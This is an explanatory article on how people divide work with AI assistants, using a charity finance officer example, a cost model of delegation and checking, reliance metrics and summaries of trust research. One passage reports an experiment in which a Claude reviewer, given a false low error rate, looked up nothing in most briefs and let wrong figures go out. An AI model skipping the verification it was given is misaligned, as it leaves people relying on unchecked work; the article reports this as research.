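# How trust, AI literacy and the ability to edit outputs shape the division of work between people and AI assistants

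## What is being divided, and the terms needed to discuss it

People who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini divide their work with it. They keep some tasks, ask for a draft of others and correct it, and hand some over entirely. This division is called task allocation, and it covers who decides, who does the work and who checks it. How people divide the work depends partly on how closely their trust matches the assistant's reliability, what they know about AI and the task, and whether they can edit the assistant's output.

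Suppose the finance officer of a small charity has to send her trustees a four-page report on the year's spending, with a table of totals, percentage changes from the year before, and a paragraph explaining why heating costs rose. She can do all the work herself. She can give an AI assistant the ledger, ask for a draft, then fix the errors and rewrite what she dislikes. She can have the assistant produce the finished report, then read it through and check some of the figures against the ledger before sending it. Or she can let the assistant compile the report and email it to the trustees without her ever opening it.

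In each case, it is easy to see who writes and who checks, but harder to see who decides what. The officer always decides that there will be a report, but whoever writes the first draft also chooses which costs to comment on and which year to use for comparison. An officer who only edits the draft may never notice that those were choices.

The assistant can send the report on its own only if it is an agent, meaning an AI system that does multi-step work by taking actions, such as running code or booking travel.

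### Before and after the output exists

Delegation means letting the AI do all or part of a task before seeing what it will produce. Adoption means accepting, changing or rejecting an AI output after seeing it. The officer delegates when she uploads the ledger and asks for a report. She makes an adoption decision when she reads the heating paragraph and keeps it, rewrites it or deletes it. If she never opens the report, she has delegated without making an adoption decision.

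When she delegates, she has only her expectation of what the assistant will do, but by the time she adopts the text, she can check it against the ledger. Checking helps only to the extent that she notices the errors. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that a user notices when checking its work. If the draft contains five wrong figures and she catches three, her detection rate is 60%.

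Researchers use these words in different ways. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use "delegation" to mean letting an AI's answer stand without revision, which is adoption as defined above. They contrast it with consultation, where the user asks for ideas and keeps the final decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes between consulting an AI, having it draft and having it act on the user's behalf. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates handing an agent a whole task from taking advice, because the agent may also plan and carry out actions.

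Editability is how much, and how easily, a user can change an AI output or plan before it takes effect. A word-processor report with a spreadsheet whose formulas still work is highly editable. A picture of the same table is much less editable, and an email that has reached the trustees can't be edited at all. If the assistant lists its planned steps before starting, the officer can correct the comparison year by typing four digits. Once the report is written, the same correction means redoing every percentage and probably some of the prose.

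The officer also brings two kinds of knowledge. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and badly, and how to use and check them. An officer with AI literacy knows that a language model can give a plausible cause for the heating bill when nothing in the ledger supports it, and that she should ask which entries the explanation rests on. Task expertise is knowledge of the subject matter, such as knowing that a grant which arrived in March belongs in next year's accounts. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A young volunteer who knows a great deal about prompting may not notice that the grant is in the wrong year, and an old bookkeeper who does notice may assume the software looked up the cause it invented.

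Some writing on human-AI collaboration assumes that users have task expertise. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes patterns for dividing work and explicitly assumes that the user is a domain expert who can assess the output. Weiss notes that the patterns do not directly apply to novices or learners.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the AI will do a given task well. The officer can hold this belief without acting on it. Reliance is the act of delegating to the AI or adopting its output.

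Suppose the assistant almost always adds up the ledger correctly but often guesses at causes. It blames the heating bill on a cold winter, when the charity had opened a second building. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand, so an officer with calibrated trust expects correct totals and doubts the explanation. Over-trust is believing the AI is more reliable than it is. If the officer believes the explanation, she over-trusts the assistant, and sending that paragraph to the trustees is over-reliance. Under-trust is believing the AI is less reliable than it is. If she suspects the totals, she under-trusts it, and adding up four hundred entries by hand is under-reliance. Over-reliance lets mistakes go out, while under-reliance wastes time. The same officer can make both errors in one report, and her general opinion of the assistant may then look about right because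 the two errors cancel out.

How much a user relies on a system can differ from how much she trusts it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) points out that a user may trust a system and still verify its output, or keep a task that feels personally meaningful or risky. The same user may hand work to a system she trusts less when fatigue or a lack of time or expertise makes the work hard to do alone. Our officer may write a letter to a bereaved donor herself even if she is sure that the assistant could write a good one. She may also leave in the heating paragraph despite doubting it, because the trustees meet the next day.

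*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) uses an earlier framework in which willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty and risk as well as trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* raises the concern that handing over an activity may take away some of what a person gets from doing it, even when the result is good.

Lack of time can increase or reduce reliance on automation. John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, described machine operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not, because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. With a chat assistant, much of that effort goes into explaining the task. If the officer needs twenty minutes to explain the charity's account codes for a table she could make in ten, she will probably make the table herself, whatever she thinks of the assistant's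 arithmetic. If she has no time to write the report herself, she takes what the assistant gives her. A log of what people hand over is therefore a record of reliance, not a direct measure of trust.

### From autopilots to chat assistants

Most of these ideas are older than language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three problems with how people use and deploy automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance. In the charity, a director would do this by ordering all reports to go through the assistant and leaving the officer with whatever work remains. Misuse and disuse correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance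 by the user, but abuse is other people's decision, so users do not always choose the division of work themselves.

The accidents that shaped this literature involved physical machines. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), used both cases to argue that the goal should be appropriate trust, which may mean less trust.

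They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition researchers still use. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can each interrupt this sequence, so trust guides reliance without fully determining it. They think trust matters most where the machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, a description that fits language models rather well.

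Lee and See named three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- **Performance** is what the automation does and how reliably. The officer has seen the assistant get last year's totals right.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether that way of working suits the situation. She knows that it computes totals by running code over the ledger.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether she is using it as they intended. She knows whether its makers meant it for accounts.

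Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. An officer whose trust is based only on a run of correct totals has little reason to keep trusting after the first wrong one.

Besides whether trust is too high or too low, they considered its resolution, functional specificity and temporal specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the assistant were right 99% of the time on sums and 60% on explanations, but the officer's confidence fell only from 85% to 80%, the resolution of her trust would be poor. Functional specificity is whether she trusts particular functions separately or the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is whether her trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next, for example when this year's ledger arrives as a blurry scan.

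The machines are mainly what has changed since 2004. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review research on trust in systems that converse and take on many kinds of task. They list Lee and See's definition among the most cited, but they think the older emphasis on performance is too narrow. Users also judge whether a system is ethical and sincere, which they call moral trust. The finance officer might reasonably rate the assistant's arithmetic highly but doubt that it will tell her the ledger does not explain the heating bill, rather than make up an explanation.

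The review also separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system reliable, but users judge its reliability from whatever cues they have, and they can misjudge it. Different people trust the same system differently, partly because of their motives. Some may rely on an AI because it gives a convenient answer or lets them shift some of the blame. "Do people trust AI?" is therefore too vague a question, and Everett and colleagues want researchers to specify which AI, and for what. They also warn that findings about older automation, and even about the algorithms of a decade ago, may become outdated.

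Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI at all. They argue that trust between people involves good will and commitment, so a machine can at most be relied on, like a chair. The objection has force when AI is called a trustworthy partner, but much less when "trust" means only the belief that the AI will do a task well, since that belief doesn't require crediting the machine with intentions.

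### Five roles for the user

The four ways of producing the charity's report are points on a longer scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The version now used for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after what is left for the user to do. The table applies the paper's five roles to the charity's report. The example systems also come from the paper and reflect the products as of June 2025.

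| User's role | The charity's report | How the officer can change the work | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans and drives the work; the agent suggests a formula or summarizes a page on request | She controls the whole workflow, and the agent acts only when she calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| Collaborator | The agent proposes a plan; she edits it, gives the agent the totals and keeps the explanations | She edits the agent's work directly and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa |
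| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which costs the trustees care about | She comments and requests changes, but may be unable to edit or take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, or permission to e-mail the trustees | She approves or refuses, and can set in advance which actions need approval | Devin, Manus |
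| Observer | The agent compiles the report and sends it | She can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

(OpenAI's product called Operator belongs, confusingly, with the collaborators.)

The step from collaborator to consultant matters most for editability. A collaborator can fix a figure directly in the shared document, whereas a consultant may have to describe the fix in a message and wait for the agent to make it. But the roles only describe the user's part while the agent is working. If an agent leaves a finished report on the officer's computer, she can still open and rewrite it, however little say she had while the agent was running.

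Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as the developer's decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job, so better models do not by themselves turn users into observers. A user's role also does not determine what the user actually does. For example, an approver can click "yes" without reading, which is a general problem with approving agents' actions.

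A single scale also leaves out initiative, meaning whether the AI waits for input or acts on its own. Weiss treats this as a separate dimension from autonomy. An assistant that keeps offering suggestions while the officer types has plenty of initiative, even if it can do nothing until she accepts one.

A product does not have one fixed place on the scale either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that most operated across a range of levels. In some chat products, the user was an operator in ordinary conversation but anywhere from a consultant to an observer in "deep research" mode. Users of browser agents were approvers or observers. On business platforms, the level changed with the stage of work. People configured an agent by hand, and it could then run on triggers such as an incoming e-mail, with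 no human involvement in the task itself. ChatGPT Agent could answer a question or act on a website from the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will set off actions with real consequences.

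## When handing a task over pays: a simple model

Suppose the charity's finance officer also files a monthly claim with a funder, copying figures from the ledger into a two-page form. The job takes her half an hour. If a figure is wrong, somebody spends five hours writing to the funder and refiling. She can fill in the form herself, send the assistant's version unchecked, or check and edit the assistant's version before sending it.

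The model below is only an illustration, and its values are invented. It expresses both working time and losses from errors in minutes so that they can be added together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time to do the task herself | 30 |
| h | Chance that her own work is right | 0.9 |
| p | Chance that the AI's work is right | varies |
| L | Cost of an error that gets out | 300 |
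| s | Time to write the prompt | 2 |
| c | Time to check the AI's work | 8 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.75 |
| e | Cost of fixing an error she has caught | 10 |

Each way of working has an expected cost, meaning the average over many claims:

- Doing the task herself costs T + (1 − h)L.
- Delegating without checking costs s + (1 − p)L.
- Delegating, checking and editing costs s + c + (1 − p)[d·e + (1 − d)L].

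Doing the claim herself takes an average of 60 minutes, with 30 spent on the work and 30 lost to the one claim in ten that she gets wrong. The term in square brackets is the average time she loses to an AI error when she checks. She catches three errors in four and spends 10 minutes on each, but loses 300 minutes to each one she misses, so the average is 82.5 minutes. Checked delegation therefore takes 10 + 82.5(1 − p) minutes, which is less than 60 when p exceeds 0.39. If she checks, an assistant that gets six claims in ten wrong is still just worth using.

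A check takes her 8 minutes and saves 290 minutes for each error she catches. She catches three quarters of the assistant's errors, so checking saves an average of 217.5 minutes per error. Checking therefore saves time overall when the assistant is wrong more than 3.7% of the time, and unchecked delegation is best only when p is above 0.96.

| | Checked delegation beats doing it herself when p exceeds | Unchecked delegation is best when p exceeds |
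|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| A caught error means redoing the task (e = 60) | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| She catches one error in four (d = 0.25) | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Redoing the task counts as 60 minutes rather than 30 because she runs her usual risk of getting it wrong. With the low detection rate, the assistant has to be much better before it is worth using. She should also stop checking at a lower value of p, since a check that catches so few errors isn't worth 8 minutes. If she catches fewer than one error in seven, checking is never worthwhile, so she should do the claim herself when p is below 0.81 and send the assistant's version unread when p is higher.

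In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyze a more general model with the same three options, in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. They prove that workers switch abruptly between options, so two workers who differ slightly in their ability to catch errors may divide the same work quite differently. They also find that reducing the effort of a correction to 80% of that of a full redo changes very little. Similarly, for the charity's claim, lowering e from 60 to 48 moves the 0.58 in the table only to 0.55. Being able to edit an output makes a real difference when correcting it is much quicker than redoing it.

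Longer tasks show more clearly how much depends on e. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI models on professional work and estimated the savings for an expert who tries a model, reviews the output and does the task herself if the output isn't good enough. Lijo reworked their numbers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a draft (using graders' time as a stand-in). Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert has to start again in the other 61% of cases, the average task still takes 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. If those drafts take no time to fix, the average task takes under two hours, a speed-up of 3.56 times. Newer models have a higher p than GPT-5, but even a perfect, instant model could not give a speed-up of more than 3.7 times while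 experts spend 109 minutes on review. All these estimates assume that the reviewer misses nothing.

### What wrong trust costs

Suppose the assistant gets 80% of claims right. A claim takes 62 minutes on average if the person sends the assistant's work unchecked, 60 if they do it alone, and 26.5 if they delegate it and check the result.

An officer who believes that p is 0.98 expects unchecked delegation to take 8 minutes and checked delegation nearly 12, so she skips the check and loses 35.5 minutes per claim. An officer who believes that p is 0.35 expects checked delegation to take almost 64 minutes, so she keeps the task and loses 33.5 minutes. Both calculate correctly but start from the wrong value of p.

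But an officer can misjudge the assistant without losing anything. If she puts p at 0.60, she under-trusts it, yet she still checks and edits its work, as she would if she knew the truth. Any belief between 0.39 and 0.96 leads to the same choice. This range exists partly because the model allows only one kind of check, which takes 8 minutes or doesn't happen. In Lijo's model the worker decides how long to look, so any error of belief makes her look for too long or not long enough. The loss from over-trusting by a factor of ten, such as believing the error rate is 1% when it is 10%, can then be nearly five times the loss from under-trusting by the same factor. The charity example shows no such imbalance because its distrustful officer stops using the assistant, whereas a distrustful worker in Lijo's model only checks too much.

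Over-trust is also harder to notice. The officer who skips the check spends 2 minutes per claim instead of about 11.5, and she sees that saving every month. Four in five claims cause no complaint, but the fifth takes five hours of work, perhaps weeks later and perhaps by someone else.

Lijo tested the effect of belief alone, though with AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs that another model had drafted, and its instructions assigned a number of minutes to each look-up and each missed error. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the assigned minutes, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. In this test, a false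 belief about p was enough to produce over-reliance, but people may not follow the arithmetic as closely.

Learning the true p takes a long time. To be 95% confident that the assistant is wrong less than 3.7% of the time, the officer would need to check about 80 claims thoroughly and find them all correct. At one claim a month, that would take more than six years, and she will be using a different assistant by then.

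In this model, trust is the user's estimate of p. AI literacy and task expertise affect how accurate that estimate is. They also affect d, the share of errors the user catches, because a person who knows where language models go wrong, or where grants belong in the accounts, catches more errors. Editability determines e, the time a fix takes. When missed errors do a lot of damage, catching errors matters more than fixing them quickly. At p = 0.80, making every fix instant saves 1.5 minutes per claim, while raising the detection rate from 0.75 to 0.95 saves 11.6 minutes.

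The form of the output also affects c and d. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their example is a maze, where checking a path the AI has drawn is quicker than finding one. A claim form that cites the ledger line behind each figure is similarly quick to check.

### What the model leaves out

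The model leaves out several reasons to keep a task that are unrelated to accuracy, such as the officer's enjoyment of her work. It also leaves out learning. She presumably learned to recognize wrong claims by filling claims in herself, so handing them all over may lower her detection rate in later years. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that studies of reliance rarely measure such loss of skill.

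The model also leaves out who bears the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong claim takes up only 30 minutes of the officer's own time, and her colleagues deal with the rest. Doing the claim alone now takes her 33 minutes on average, checked delegation 13 and unchecked delegation 8. She therefore sends the assistant's work unread, even though she correctly believes that p is 0.80, and the charity as a whole loses 62 minutes per claim, slightly more than before it had an assistant. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. In their model, a more capable AI can make this worse, because people who are poor at checking may stop doing the work themselves. Since such a worker's trust is already accurate, her employer would have to make her bear more of the loss or reward her for checking.

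The formulas also treat the AI's errors as unrelated to the user's. If the officer and the assistant both put the March grant in the wrong year, the form will match what she already believes, and her detection rate for that error will be close to zero, whatever her average rate. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed a similar effect in trivia tournaments, where teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems and then gave a final one. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to take the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all questions where the team was wrong and an AI was right.

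Finally, the model takes L as known, but the officer may not know it well. Lijo therefore calculates the L at which the decision flips and lets the user judge whether her own is higher or lower. At p = 0.80, unchecked delegation saves 28 minutes per claim over working alone but produces ten more wrong claims per hundred, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong claim is less than 280 minutes. Lijo did the same calculation for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because it suited the model poorly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes.

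### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Experimenters usually count errors without weighting them by how much harm they do. Typically, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this.

The simplest measures look only at the AI's answer and the final one. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong AI answers after which the user ends up wrong, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers after which the user ends up wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes people whom the AI misled with people who would have been wrong anyway. They count only the cases where the first answer and the AI's answer differ in correctness, and define two rates:

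- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched, divided by all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user did not switch, divided by all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong.

Under-reliance is 1 − RAIR, and over-reliance is 1 − RSR. A user who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR.

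Suppose the officer goes through 100 expenses, deciding whether the funder's rules allow each one, and then sees the assistant's verdict and decides again.

| Her first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and her RSR is 7/10, or 70%. Other studies would describe the same afternoon differently:

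| What the study divides by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, or all right, AI answers | 13/20 = 65% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Cases where only the user, or only the AI, was right at first (Schemmer and colleagues) | 3/10 = 30% | 8/20 = 40% |
| All initial disagreements (the formulas in Raees and Papangelis) | 3/30 = 10% | 8/30 = 27% |
| All cases | 3% | 8% |

Her over-reliance is anywhere from 3% to 65%, depending on the denominator. She is far too trusting if the denominator is all the AI's answers, but too suspicious if it is any of the others.

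Published rates differ at least as much. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple text classifier. Those who saw the advice without explanations had an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, which means 70% under-reliance and 28% over-reliance. Gor and colleagues reported corresponding rates of 3.9% and 1.7% for their trivia teams. The studies differ too much for this gap to show that people got better at using AI between 2023 and 2026. The hotel study deliberately made half of its advice wrong, while at least one of a trivia team's two AIs had the right answer 78% of the time. Gor and colleagues also calculated over-reliance across all the questions where the team was right and at least one AI was wrong, including those where the other AI agreed with the team. On about half the questions, the players had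 no answer or little confidence in it, and they nearly always took an AI's answer. These cases probably lower the under-reliance rate, because people can't stick with an answer they don't have.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI that does worse than the user would have done. It compares the AI with the person instead of with the right answer, so the ten expenses that both the officer and the assistant got wrong would not count against her. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a benchmark of the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the human's answers and the AI's.

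That benchmark shows how counting can make a better strategy look worse. If the officer has only the two answers to go on, her best rule is to follow the assistant whenever they differ, because it is right in 20 of those 30 cases. She would finish with 80 right answers instead of 79, but her RSR would fall to zero and her over-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues count it, would rise from 30% to 100%. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the answer turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether relying on the AI was a sensible policy. Most experiments use the first standard, while the cost model uses the second. An officer who follows the best strategy under the cost model at p = 0.80 still sends out one wrong claim in twenty, and an outcome-graded study would record each of those as over-reliance.

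All these counts suit questions with one right answer, which the user either accepts or rejects. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no single right answer, and that few studies let people change what the AI gives them. An officer who keeps nine lines of the assistant's form and corrects the tenth has neither accepted nor rejected its work, so none of the rates above covers her case.

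## How trust forms and how it turns into delegation

In the cost model, the finance officer's choice depended on p, her estimate of how often the assistant is right. At first she can base this estimate only on her general impression of AI. She then revises it as she sees the assistant get some claims right and others wrong.

### Updating a belief from experience

The Beta-Binomial model describes how a perfectly rational person would do this. It treats her starting belief as if it came from imagined past answers, α of them right and β wrong, so her initial estimate of the assistant's accuracy is α/(α + β). After seeing n real answers, s of them right, she adds them to the imagined ones, and her estimate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n).

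Suppose the officer expects the assistant to get 80% of claims right, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen ten claims, eight right and two wrong. She then checks five claims thoroughly and finds two right and three wrong. Her estimate should fall to (8 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 66.7%. Someone who starts from the same belief but adjusts only half as much as she should ends up at 73.3%.

| Claim | Assistant's answer | Correct estimate | Estimate at half the rate |
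|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | Right | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| 2 | Wrong | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| 3 | Wrong | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| 4 | Right | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | Wrong | 66.7% | 73.3% |

A rational person with a firmer starting belief would also end up at 73.3%. If the officer's 80% were worth 25 imagined claims instead of ten, the same five claims would take her to 22/30. A researcher who knows only the officer's beliefs before and after can't tell whether she updates slowly or was very sure to begin with. The researcher could find out by asking her what she would believe if the next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. In the model, those two beliefs differ by 1/(α + β + 1), which is 9.1 percentage points if her starting belief is worth ten claims and 3.8 if it is worth 25.

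The person with the firm belief eventually reaches the truth, but the one who takes half-steps gets only halfway there. If the assistant is right 40% of the time, an officer who starts out believing it is right 80% of the time and takes half-steps will end up believing 60%, however many claims she checks.

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues used this model as a benchmark in an experiment with 240 US adults. Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, and the order of the tasks varied. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of the 7,200 rounds, the participant decided whether to answer or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was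 to be right next time. Because participants chose before they saw the AI's answer, they were deciding whether to delegate rather than whether to adopt an answer.

People updated their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the correct rate (0.52, where 1 would be fully rational). To measure how firm the starting beliefs were, the researchers asked the two what-if questions above. Many replies failed the quality checks, and the strictest check left only 3,430 updates to analyze. Looser checks kept up to 6,560 and gave rates of 0.47 to 0.49. Noise in the what-if replies may explain some of the shortfall, since it would tend to lower the measured rate even if people updated correctly. Still, the result agrees with decades of psychological research on conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little. Other experiments, however, have found that trust drops sharply after a few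 visible errors.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form a general impression of the assistant instead of starting afresh with each task.

Part of this link may exist only because some people think well of AI whatever the task. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant. However, each person changed task only twice, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect. The AI's accuracy gives better evidence because the researchers set it. For every 10 points by which the AI had been more accurate on the previous task, participants started the next one about 0.9 points higher. The difference between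 30% and 90% accuracy therefore amounted to about five points, so experience with one task does seem to affect expectations of the next, but not by much.

Carry-over can be reasonable, because an assistant that is good at one task is often somewhat better at others too. It misleads people when the assistant's reliability varies a lot between tasks, as it does for the charity's assistant with sums and explanations. Suppose a year of correct totals has raised the officer's belief in the assistant to 95%, while a colleague who gave it messier ledgers is at 75%. If the experiment's 3 to 4 points per 10 apply to them, the officer will start out 6 to 8 points more confident in the assistant's explanations than her colleague is, even if the explanations are equally bad.

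That is a small head start, and the experiment's participants could correct it because they saw the right answer after every round. The officer may never find out that the assistant invented the reason for the heating bill. If nobody tells her, she has no evidence to update her belief, so it matters little whether she updates at half the correct rate or the full one.

### Belief, self-confidence and AI literacy

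Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. Rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher was associated with 21% higher odds of delegating in the next round, while 10 more points of self-confidence was associated with 14% lower odds, each with the other held constant. Perceived AI accuracy was the stronger predictor, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. It mattered most in the grammar task and least in the picture task, where people delegated most anyway.

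The experiment also measured AI literacy with a questionnaire. People who scored higher expected more of the AI before they had seen it work, by about 2.3 points for each point on the scale. Literacy could affect delegation by raising people's belief in the AI's accuracy, but the researchers found no sign of a separate effect once they accounted for that belief. The higher scorers' optimism wasn't necessarily well founded, since the AI got 70% of the grammar items wrong.

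A general disposition to trust automation had a larger effect on expectations. Each point on a five-point scale added 7 to 8 points to the starting belief, and more trusting people also delegated more than less trusting people with the same level of belief.

### Which tasks people say they would hand over

Three tasks are too few to show what makes people delegate one kind of work and keep another. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, compared 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer, and later task-by-task studies build on their framework. They proposed that four factors determine how much of a task people want to delegate:

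- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it and finds it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it needs, and how confident the person is that a human can do it.
- **Risk:** how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone has to answer for it.
- **Trust:** whether the AI seems able to do the task and likely to protect the person's interests, and whether the person needs to understand its reasons.

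They then surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analyzed 992 responses. Each respondent rated one task on these factors and chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a human leading with AI help, an AI leading with human help, or full automation. Most preferred AI to be involved but not in charge. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favored full automation.

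Trust was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Belief in the AI's ability correlated with the preferred level of automation at 0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and at 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Trust that the AI would protect their interests had the next-highest correlations, at 0.48 and 0.52. People wanted to delegate less when a task needed social skills or creativity. The need to understand the AI's reasons had no significant correlation with the preferred level of automation, and neither did risk or motivation after correction for the number of tests.

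But motivation may still matter for particular tasks. Respondents gave the AI fairly similar ratings for its ability to read bedtime stories to their child (3.2 out of 5) and to schedule an important business meeting (3.6), but they wanted to keep most of the storytelling and let the AI lead on the scheduling. This seems to be because they found the stories far more rewarding, even though they rated the meeting as riskier. These figures are averages of about five people per task, so they can only illustrate the possibility.

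Even a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in preferences. Lubars and Tan also warn that their survey may overstate the importance of trust, because it measured few factors and left out details people would have in real situations, such as which company made the AI and how well it performed.

The survey predates chat assistants, but trust remains a strong predictor in a newer survey about AI agents. Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 US adults who had used AI about nine of 45 possible uses each. They wanted agents to do more in communication and travel than in health or professional work. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, as did those who had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Privacy worries had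 no separate effect. Some of this is close to circular, since one of the strongest predictors was how far people wanted the AI to take the lead, which is nearly the same as how much they wanted it to do.

The survey asked how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it "could do this task for you completely". Many still wanted to stay involved. They also described in their own words how the AI should work. In 48% of these answers, they wanted it to carry out the task or act for them, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them, with many wanting both. Only about 9% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override the AI's work, so people who want to stay involved may not be thinking of formal approval.

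### How reliance changes over weeks

Surveys record what people want at one moment, whereas Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) followed people over three sessions in each of six studies, reported in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Journal of Management Studies). Participants rated companies' creditworthiness, saw the rating from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their own. The studies concern adoption of the AI's ratings rather than delegation of the task, but they show the effects of repeated experience with an AI.

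*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), an earlier conference paper by the same team (Lee, Woo and colleagues), describes two such experiments in detail. Over about two months, 257 business students in South Korea each rated 30 firms on a 20-step scale, and learned how well they had done only at the end of each session. They accepted the AI's advice in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, or about a third. They were about 7 percentage points more likely to accept the advice for each step between it and their own rating. But when they changed their rating, they closed a smaller share of a large gap than of a small one. Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that people start from their own first estimate and don't adjust it enough. Students who moved closer to the AI's rating were more accurate, as expected with an AI that was better at the task.

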